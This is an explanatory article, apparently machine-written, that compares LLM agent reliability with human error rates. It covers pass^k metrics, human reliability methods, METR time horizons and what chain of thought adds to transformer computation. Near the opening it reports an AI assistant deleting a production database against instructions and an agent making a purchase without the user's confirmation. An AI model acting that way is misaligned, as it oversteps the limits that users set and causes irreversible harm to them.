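# Can large language models become as reliable as people, and which designs might get them there?

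## What is being compared, and how reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Chat assistants and coding tools run on LLMs, and so do agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions such as searching a database or booking a flight. The best models solve mathematics and programming problems that few people could, but they sometimes fail at errands that most adults would manage. Researchers disagree about whether this unevenness will fade as models improve. They also disagree about what a dependable system needs: written-out reasoning, a memory, a separate component that plans or checks, or a different kind of network.

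*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that seemed capable in testing and then failed in use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper also cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

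### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The loop stops when the software picks a token that marks the end. Engineers call this autoregressive generation.

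Because the model picks each token partly at random, the same request can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Developers can remove most of the randomness by always taking the most likely token, although small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. The generation loop also has no step for erasing tokens. Each token becomes input for everything after it, so a mistake stands unless the model later writes a correction.

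Training happens in stages with different targets. In the first and largest stage, the network takes in a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that came next in the text more probable. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) compares this to behavioural cloning, in which a machine learns a skill by copying recorded examples. Because the target is resemblance to the training text, a true sentence and a common mistake both count as good predictions if people write both.

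Reinforcement learning comes later and works on whole answers. The model writes several attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. The scorer may be a person, a second network trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check such as a test suite for code or the known answer to an arithmetic problem. A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is correct. Reinforcement learning changes the training target from likely text to high-scoring text, which is closer to what users want if the scorer is sound, but a flawed scorer makes the target flawed too. The model still writes one token at a time.

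### One trip, four designs

Someone might ask an LLM agent to plan three days in Chicago for two people from Denver, for at most $1,400 in all. Trip planning became a common test for these agents after Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published *TravelPlanner*, which contains 1,225 requests of this kind, each with at least one workable answer. Its checks cover eight common-sense rules, such as keeping each day's activities in the city where the travellers are and not repeating a restaurant, and up to five demands from the request itself, such as the budget or room type. The people who wrote the reference plans spent an average of twelve minutes on each.

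The budget is hard to meet because spending on one part of the trip leaves less for the rest. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), budget constraints cause 45% of the failures of ReAct, a widely used method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. The days of departure and return typically take 40–50% of the money, so a planner that divides the budget evenly across days misallocates it. A plan also fails if it breaks any single requirement. On *TREK* (2026), a more recent test of travel agents, GPT-5.6 avoided invented facts on 94.9% of the solvable tasks but produced a fully feasible plan on only 46.2%.

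**A pure LLM** answers directly, with no notes, outside memory or control program. Suppose the request includes a list of fares, room rates and other prices. The model starts writing the plan for the first day and soon names a hotel at $190 a night, before it has listed the cost of any meals or museum tickets. The network does some calculation for each token, and it may well have learned which hotels suit which budgets. But that calculation is limited, and the total at the end may be a plausible figure rather than the correct sum. If the request didn't include prices, the model would have to supply them from its weights, and some might be hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact.

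**An LLM with a scratchpad** writes intermediate steps, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. For the Chicago trip, it might list $480 for flights, $380 for two hotel nights, $420 for meals and $160 for tickets, add them to get $1,440, and find that this is $40 over budget. It then tries a room at $165 a night, gets a new total of $1,390, and only then writes the itinerary. Because the running total is in the text, every later token can depend on it, and the itinerary the traveller receives doesn't include the hotel that was too expensive. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to use a long scratchpad well.

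The same network can often work with or without writing out its reasoning first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) notes that current models let developers set the reasoning effort anywhere from none to high. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on travel planning with thinking turned on and made fewer calls to its search tools, averaging 72.9 per task compared with 79.5 without it. Writing out its reasoning first seems to have reduced trial and error.

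**An LLM with external memory** can write to a store outside the network and read from it later. Xie and colleagues distinguish the long-term memory in a model's weights, which training fixes, from the short-term memory of its context, the text it can read during a task. Neither suits a long search very well. Their agents searched almost four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and the accumulated results risked exceeding the context limit. So the researchers gave the agents a tool named NotebookWrite, which lets an agent record the $480 flights when it finds them, drop the rest of the search results, and read the notebook when it writes the plan. A store that lasts between conversations could also keep the fact that one of the travellers will not fly before nine. But the stored information may be wrong, and a wrong fare will spoil next month's plan as well as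 this one.

**A hybrid system** joins an LLM to a separate component for search, planning, checking or control. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built one for trips. The work goes in stages:

1. The LLM turns the request into a list of steps in plain language, for instance that the first journey falls on the first day and the last journey on the last.
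2. It translates each step into program code that states a condition.
3. A solver, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, looks for an itinerary that meets all the conditions at once.
4. The LLM puts the solver's result into readable prose.

If no itinerary meets all the conditions, the solver identifies the ones that conflict. For a couple who want a five-star hotel on $1,400, the LLM can then suggest a larger budget or a plainer hotel, and the solver tries again. Given enough time, the solver is certain to find a plan if there is one, though Hao and colleagues stopped it after thirty minutes per request. This guarantee covers only the conditions as the LLM wrote them down. If the LLM enters one traveller when the request had two, the solver will return a plan that meets the conditions it was given but doesn't fit the request.

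Real systems often combine these designs. A commercial agent typically has a scratchpad, some form of notebook and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. A reasoning model with access to a computer may write and run a budget calculation even if no one designed it as a hybrid. The dispute is therefore mainly about which part makes a system dependable, and whether that part has to be separate from the language model.

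### System 1 and System 2

Much of the argument uses two terms from psychology, System 1 and System 2. In *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes System 1 as thought that runs automatically and quickly, with little or no effort, such as completing the phrase "bread and ..." or answering 2 + 2. System 2 is mental work that takes effort and attention, such as filling out a tax form or multiplying 17 by 24. Most people see immediately that 17 times 24 is not 123, but to get 408 they have to work through steps in order and remember intermediate results. In Kahneman's account, System 1 constantly produces suggestions, and System 2 mostly accepts them but takes over when things get difficult. He warns that the two systems are "fictitious characters", a convenient way of talking, and that neither is located in a single part of the brain.

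Kahneman took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Stanovich introduced them in 1999 as neutral names for two sets of properties, but has since dropped them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, object that the labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain, when "System 1" covers many different automatic processes. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and define Type 2 by only two features. It draws on working memory, and it involves hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from what they believe to be true. Speed, bias and rule-following often go with one type or the other but don't define it, so a fast answer need not come from Type 1, and deliberate thought can be wrong. Some psychologists go further and argue that the processes differ only in degree rather than in kind,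 a view described in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026).

AI researchers adopted the simpler version. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bengio (2019) put the deep learning of the day under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2, together with planning, reasoning and logic. He asked whether larger datasets, models and computers would be enough, and listed what he thought was missing, including a grasp of causes and the ability to recombine known concepts in situations unlike the training data. He wanted a new kind of deep learning, in which networks would learn some of the strengths of symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Others assign the work of System 2 to a separate rule-based program. *Thinking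 Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* proposes a design with fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that usually apply rules, and a controller that chooses between them. The paper states that the design does not imitate how the brain works.

Since then, writers have come to apply the labels to LLMs in contradictory ways. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) follows the most common usage, which counts models such as GPT-4o as fast System 1 thinkers and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the move to System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls LLMs in general "quintessential System 2 machines", because they write token by token, and reserves System 1 for small models that return a decision in one or a few passes. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* argues almost the opposite, that even a scratchpad may be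 System 1 pattern matching in the format of System 2.

Each of these usages relies on a different property from the old list: speed, step-by-step order, or logical rule-following. Evans and Stanovich would count none of them as decisive. A scratchpad does resemble working memory in one respect, since it holds intermediate results. It is harder to tell whether a model that writes "suppose we take the cheaper hotel" is supposing anything in their sense, and we can't settle that by applying the label. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* gives the safe reading when it calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that the behaviour is similar but we can't infer anything from that about the underlying computation.

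### Ability and reliability

A person who asks whether a model can plan a trip may want to know whether it ever produces a good plan or whether it produces one every time. Researchers measure the first with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the second with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k became standard in tests of programming. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k with a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

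If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

where the raised k on the right is an ordinary power. Take a task that a model solves 95% of the time. The chance that four attempts all fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about six in a million, so pass@4 is about 99.999%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, so pass^4 is about 81%. More attempts widen the gap:

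| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 81% |
| 8 | over 99.999% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 36% |

To get through twenty attempts without a failure 95% of the time, the model would need to succeed on about 99.74% of single attempts.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the use. A programmer with a good test suite can let a model try four times and keep whatever passes, so pass@4 is close to the success rate she gets. Pass@4 is much less useful to someone who cannot tell which attempt is good. An airline whose agent changes bookings for thousands of customers gets only one try with each, and Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for that situation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

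Researchers don't know p in practice, so they estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formulas makes pass@k too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed, and makes pass^k too high. To avoid this bias in pass^k, researchers usually run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 19 successes in 20 runs, 3,876 of the 4,845 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 80%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the tasks in a benchmark.

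The powers in the formulas assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Fresh runs of one model on one request come close to this, since little differs between them except the random choice of tokens. Anything the runs share can break independence. If the flight database is down for an hour, every attempt in that hour may fail. An agent with a notebook may write down a wrong fare on its first attempt and rely on it in the next three. Gupta (2025) warns in *ReliabilityBench* that such coupling often makes the measured pass^k differ from the simple power.

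A more common mistake is to read an average over many tasks as the chance of success on each one. A model that scores 95% on a benchmark may have a 95% chance on every task, in which case its pass^4 is 81%. Or it may always solve 95 tasks in a hundred and never solve the other five, in which case pass^4 and pass@4 are both 95% and retrying doesn't help. Real models fall in between. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. If its chance had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%, so the model was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. This is partly good for users, because failures concentrated in certain tasks are easier to learn and avoid.

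Pass^k still mixes ability with consistency, because a model that always fails scores zero even though its outcomes are consistent. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate the two. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They add three further dimensions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the results are. They leave safety out of the overall average because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. A weak system can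 do well on all of these dimensions within a narrow range of tasks, and a highly capable one can do badly.

Predictability depends largely on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a planner is well calibrated, 80% of the plans it marks as 80% certain to work do work. If only 60% work, the planner is overconfident, and its users will check its plans too little.

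The last measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. The evaluation group METR usually reports the 50% horizon, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes as the task duration at which single-attempt success falls to one half. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours therefore fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and its 80% horizon is shorter.

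## How reliable people are

Time horizons use skilled people as the yardstick, but skilled people sometimes leave a task unfinished or get it wrong. Their error rate depends on their training, how tired or hurried they are, and whether anyone checks their work. "As reliable as a person" could therefore mean one error in ten attempts or one in several thousand.

### Human error in numbers

Nuclear plants and railways need figures for human error because their safety calculations cover operators as well as pumps and signals. These figures come from human reliability analysis. It assumes, as guidance from the oil and gas group HPOG puts it, that any task "has a finite probability of failure" even in the best achievable conditions, and that worse conditions raise that probability.

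One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the ergonomist Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. It sorts work into nine general types and gives each a nominal chance of error. Six of the original values show the range:

| Type of task | Nominal chance of error |
|---|---|
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 16% |
| Fairly simple task, done rapidly or with scant attention | 9% |
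| Routine, highly practised, rapid task | 2% |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar task, done by a motivated expert with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% |
| Responding to a system command with the help of accurate automated supervision | 0.002% |

An analyst then adjusts the nominal value for the conditions on the day. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give multipliers for the worst case of each condition: about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. If a condition applies only in part, the analyst estimates what share of the full effect to count:

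adjusted chance = nominal chance × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1]

with one bracket for each condition. Take a travel clerk who rebooks flights all day, which is routine, rapid work with a nominal error rate of 2%. If time pressure is at a fifth of its worst, the bracket equals (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 3, and the rate rises to 6%. Distraction at a third of its worst doubles that to 12%.

The shares are a matter of judgement, so HEART is better at comparing two situations than at predicting an exact rate. The multipliers have more support. Bell and Williams reviewed some 25,000 papers, found 180 with usable error counts and large enough samples, and left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged. They also added the time of day as a condition. People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning, a 2.4-fold difference, so any single figure for human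 error is an average over good and bad hours.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes how the analyst splits a task into smaller elements, gives each a nominal chance of error, adjusts for conditions such as stress, and allows for the effect of one error on the next. The analyst then draws a tree diagram of every path to failure and adds up their probabilities. In THERP's tables, a worker following a long written list skips any given item about once in 100 times, or three times in 1,000 if the list has boxes to tick. Over twenty items, the chance of skipping at least one is about 18% without the boxes and 6% with them. Bell and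 Holroyd cite an independent validation from 1997 that found THERP, HEART and a third method all reasonably accurate, with none clearly more accurate than the others.

Direct measurements of trivial work give similar figures. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed METR staff on tasks lasting a few seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. The staff failed 13 of 249 attempts, or about 5%, even though the researchers had dropped every task that more than one person failed. In a March note on its statistical models, METR (2026) mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks lower, at 0.5% to 1%, but uses the figure only as a rough guide.

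Expert judgement is less consistent than routine work. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that experienced radiologists who classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same image again. Familiarity with the material seems to help. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade the same proposed code changes, scores correlated at 88–91% among the code's maintainers and 50–60% among outside contractors. Expert errors also limit tests of models, because nobody can use an answer key that is wrong in 5% of cases to tell a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 96% of the time.

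### How METR timed its professionals

METR's data provide the most direct comparison of people and models on long tasks. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years' experience. On most of the longer tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

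People succeeded in 286 attempts at the longer tasks, which took from about a minute to many hours. The paper reports 558 attempts in its main text but about 460 in an appendix, so the success rate was between 51% and 62%. On the longest tasks it was often below half. This is partly due to the scoring, because for seven research-engineering tasks METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours, and roughly half of such people will score below it.

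METR calculated how long each task takes from successful attempts only. It used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Kwa and colleagues say they excluded failures because they had too few attempts to estimate a success rate for each task, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or interruption. The pay scheme also made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better prospects.

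Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, and the failure has no effect on it. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, would count the third attempt as evidence that the task can take more than six hours. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, agrees in an AXRP podcast interview (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that such failures are informative, but says that using them well would require more people per task.

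ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises model time horizons by 28–47%. The models' success rates stay the same, but the tasks they complete are estimated to be longer. The doubling time of horizons changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The choice of people matters more than their failures. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human data is also scarce for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

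If METR's professionals are scored the same way as the models, their 50% time horizon is about an hour and a half. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025, so it was ahead of them on this measure. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. They would have expected about eight hours, since METR was paying people to spend up to that long on a task.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* treats the recorded human failures as an accurate measure of human reliability. It estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to the human rate. This length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But when the two success rates fall almost equally fast as tasks get longer, a slight change in either curve greatly changes the length at which they meet. By Claude Opus 4.5 the slopes were about equal, which explains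 the title of a later comment, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or more than 800,000 years. The figure depends on how often people fail at the longest tasks, where METR trusts its human data least.

### Three yardsticks and an engineering target

The lowest of three possible standards is **an unaided person** who is new to the material. METR's contractors nearly fit this description, since they had the skills but didn't know the code. On five real problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it.

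**A trained person who can check their work** makes far fewer errors. In HEART's table, the error rate is 0.3% for someone following a procedure with some checking, and 0.04% for an expert doing a familiar task with plenty of time. Most people probably have this standard in mind when they call a colleague reliable, but it assumes that the person knows the job and has time to check the work.

**An organisation with review** can do better still. Suppose a clerk makes an error in 1% of bookings and a second clerk, checking from written records, misses one error in ten, which is THERP's nominal figure for routine checks. If the clerks fail independently, 0.1% of bookings are still wrong after the check, and a third clerk who checks equally well would reduce that to 0.01%. But extra people can also make errors more likely. Bell and Williams cite a study in which learner drivers were 1.29 times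 as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car, and HEART now raises the error rate by a fifth for each person beyond those a task needs. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* argues that safety research should look beyond individual mistakes to the whole system in which people work.

Engineers set stricter targets for equipment that protects lives. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for functions such as an emergency shutdown. At the strictest level, the chance that the function fails dangerously when needed must be below one in 10,000. For functions that run continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. In HEART, an expert on a familiar task makes four errors in 10,000 attempts, which is too many to meet the one-in-10,000 target. Only HEART's task type with automated supervision meets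 it. Safety engineers therefore don't rely on a person alone for such functions. They add interlocks and alarms, and the British nuclear regulator ONR expects operators to analyse every human action on which safety depends.

Showing that a system meets a stricter reliability target takes more tasks. If a system completes 300 varied tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on tasks of that kind. In a January note, METR (2026) also gives about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths as the minimum for measuring a 99% time horizon. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 consecutive tasks without a failure.

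A fair comparison gives the model and the person the same help. It compares a model working alone with a person working alone, and it compares a company's reviewed output with the output of a model whose work also goes through tests and review. How reliable a model needs to be depends on the job. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are damaging or hard to spot. A much lower rate may be enough for a first draft that someone will read anyway.

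### What error rates leave out

Two workers with the same error rate can cause very different amounts of trouble, and much depends on whether they notice their mistakes. If a clerk books the wrong date but corrects it a minute later, the traveller never finds out. Bell and Holroyd say that THERP puts more weight on such recovery than most methods do. Models have improved in this respect. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, and OpenAI's later model o1 in 2 of 32. But half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, by submitting a nonsensical answer or one it hadn't checked.

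Reliability also depends on knowing when to ask for help. An employee who isn't sure whether a customer wants a refund can ask the customer or a manager. METR's tasks gave neither people nor models anyone to ask, so the results don't measure this skill. The nearest evidence is that agents in the 2025 study often guessed how an unfamiliar programming interface worked and read the manual only after an error, although the instructions included its location.

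People also get better with practice. HEART's factor of 17 for unfamiliar tasks suggests how much a newcomer may improve by learning a job, so a person's error rate on the first day is a poor guide to their error rate in the sixth month. Whether a model can improve this way depends largely on its memory.

Finally, we can't tell from one worker's error rate whether several workers will fail together. For the clerks, we assumed that they fail independently. THERP has a correction for when they don't. If a checker working independently would miss a share N of errors, the share becomes (1 + N)/2 under what THERP calls high dependence. A checker who would otherwise miss 10% would then miss 55%, perhaps because she trusts her colleague and only glances at the screen. The pair would send out 0.55% of bookings with errors instead of 0.1%.

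Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they may well share errors more often than two people do. If each copy fails on 5% of tasks, and a tenth of those failures come from a misunderstanding that every copy shares, two copies would both fail on about 0.7% of tasks, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. Ten independent copies would almost never all fail, but ten copies with the shared misunderstanding would all fail on about 0.5% of tasks, and adding more copies wouldn't lower that rate.

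Using different models may not solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Some of that is expected, since some tasks are harder for everyone, and people's failures would correlate too. But a company usually employs people with different training and experience, while an airline may use one model for all its bookings. If that model misreads a new fare rule, every customer the rule affects may get the same wrong answer.

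## The case that a scratchpad is enough

Most people can multiply 17 by 24 if they have paper. Some researchers at AI laboratories think a language model likewise needs little more than a place to write down its steps. They argue that if developers train it to write useful steps, it can plan, check its work and change course in its own text, so a separate program for planning or checking would be a convenience at most.

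Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds a strong form of this view. After one of the company's reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, a journalist asked him whether an outside tool such as the proof checker Lean had helped. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he replied, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, adding that humans don't use Lean when they reason. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that early results persuaded him in mid-2023 that training could unlock "the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought".

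A third OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown (2026), draws an analogy with games in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture. He describes how laboratories once competed to build ever larger poker programs, and how his own lost to four professionals in 2015. Poker and Go programs became much stronger when they also spent time planning during play. Reasoning models give LLMs time to plan too, and that time has grown quickly. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. The analogy is imperfect because a separate search program did the planning in poker and Go, which makes those systems hybrids, while Brown's case depends on an LLM learning to search in writing.

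The Decoder reports a debate between a different Brown, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule produces complex results at a large enough scale. He said that models solve Olympiad problems absent from their training data and develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed, and that he saw no sign of progress levelling off. LeCun answered that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, but fails for the physical world, where the possible futures are endless. Brown was defending the network and its training in general, and his evidence concerns what models can do at their best. It doesn't establish that they are reliable, since a model that solves Olympiad problems could still get one booking in twenty wrong.

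### What a single pass can compute

Most current LLMs are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token position gathers information from earlier positions and does a small calculation with it. The result is available only to the layer above. If each calculation needs the result of the one before, the number that can be done in a single pass depends on the number of layers, which developers fix before training. A longer prompt adds parallel calculations but no layers.

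The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The obvious way to find it is to read from left to right and update the answer at each bit, which for 101101 gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. A string of a thousand bits needs a thousand such steps, each of which depends on the last, and a network with sixty layers can't do that many in one pass. It needs a shortcut, such as counting all the 1s at once and checking whether the total is even.

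Whether a transformer can take this shortcut depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If the precision stays constant as the input grows, one pass can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which mathematicians proved in the 1980s does not include parity. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a count, the limit is a larger class called TC⁰, which includes parity.

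Other problems seem to have no shortcut. Suppose someone lines up five cups, calls out a long list of rearrangements, and asks where each cup ends up. Counting doesn't help, because the order of the moves matters. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that this problem lies outside AC⁰, and that theorists widely believe it lies outside TC⁰ too.

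He, Fan and colleagues measured the limit in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), using a version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. They trained small transformers to answer without written steps, and supplied the correct running result at every position during training. A two-layer network could track up to about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. These limits barely changed with input length. They exceed the number of layers because one layer can combine several rearrangements at once.

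Ordinary benchmarks show a similar pattern. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, once with room for only a short answer and once with room to write out steps. On school word problems that take two to eight steps, writing them out raised the largest model's score from 39.9% to 93.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test mostly of factual knowledge, its score rose only from 82.0% to 84.4%. The smallest model got worse at programming when it wrote out its reasoning first, falling from 74.4% to 45.7%. The formal limit that inspired the study can't explain these results directly, because it applies only to prompts longer than any computer could hold. Kurtulush treats it as a guide to where models have trouble answering in a single pass.

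### What written steps add

Every token an LLM writes starts another pass through the network, which can read everything written so far. For the parity problem, the model can write "odd" or "even" after each bit. Each pass then needs only the last answer and the next bit, which a few layers can handle, and a thousand-bit input gets a thousand passes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as an increase in the network's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution because the output is fed back in as input.

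Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing a given number of steps. For any task that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in t steps, there is a transformer that can do it in t written steps. A transformer that writes t steps on an input of length n can do no more than a Turing machine can do in roughly t² + n² steps. The table gives the consequences.

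| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, which probably excludes finding out whether one place can be reached from another on a map of one-way streets |
| About log n (ten steps for a thousand tokens) | Slightly more at best, and probably still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the cups problem |
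| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The word "probably" is there because the limits rest on conjectures that nearly all theorists believe but nobody has proved, for example that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. The positive results assume an idealised transformer in which each attention head (the part that looks up earlier positions) divides its attention equally among some positions and ignores the rest. They also assume a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length. n³ can also be a very large number, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running so many passes of a large model would be impractical.

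Feng and colleagues proved more concrete results about two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. The numbers wrap around at a prime so that each one is a single token. If they wrap around at 11, the model might write (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 = 7 × 5 − 6 = 2 − 6 = 7, doing one operation at each stage and copying the rest. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, then for any fixed number of layers there is a problem length at which a transformer can't always give the answer directly, even if its layers may widen as a power of that length. If it writes out the derivation, five layers of fixed width are enough for expressions of every length, and four are enough for the equations, although the weights may have to be different for each maximum length.

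So in principle, the network can carry out any step-by-step procedure that an ordinary program can, as long as it has room to write. It doesn't need a separate component for long sequential calculations.

### Expressing a method and learning it

These theorems all show that suitable weights exist. They don't guarantee that training will find them, or that a trained model will choose the right token at every step. The idealised transformer attends exactly where it should, while a trained network spreads its attention and assigns some probability to wrong tokens. Over a long derivation, it has many chances to pick one.

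In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, small transformers mostly scored below 60% when they answered directly, but learned to solve the problems when trained on written derivations. However, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that the arithmetic models generalized only from 15 numbers per expression to 18. A person who can simplify an expression with 15 numbers can also simplify one with 50, though more slowly.

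On the cups problem, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained on written running results were 100% accurate at every length up to 128 moves. The researchers then put the same problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model that is thousands of times larger. The prompt described an object with 60 orientations and listed what each rotation does to each of them, so the model only had to look up one entry after another. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Beyond eight, neither it nor smaller models in the same family exceeded 7.5%. A patient person with a pencil would do much better. The small transformers were reliable because they were trained on exactly this procedure, and general training in reasoning didn't make the large model reliable at it.

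Even the small networks' performance depended on how the steps were written. When He and colleagues trained the networks to record only some of the running results, the networks did no better than guessing. They probably failed to learn something they had the capacity to do, since a network of this size can combine several moves in one pass.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

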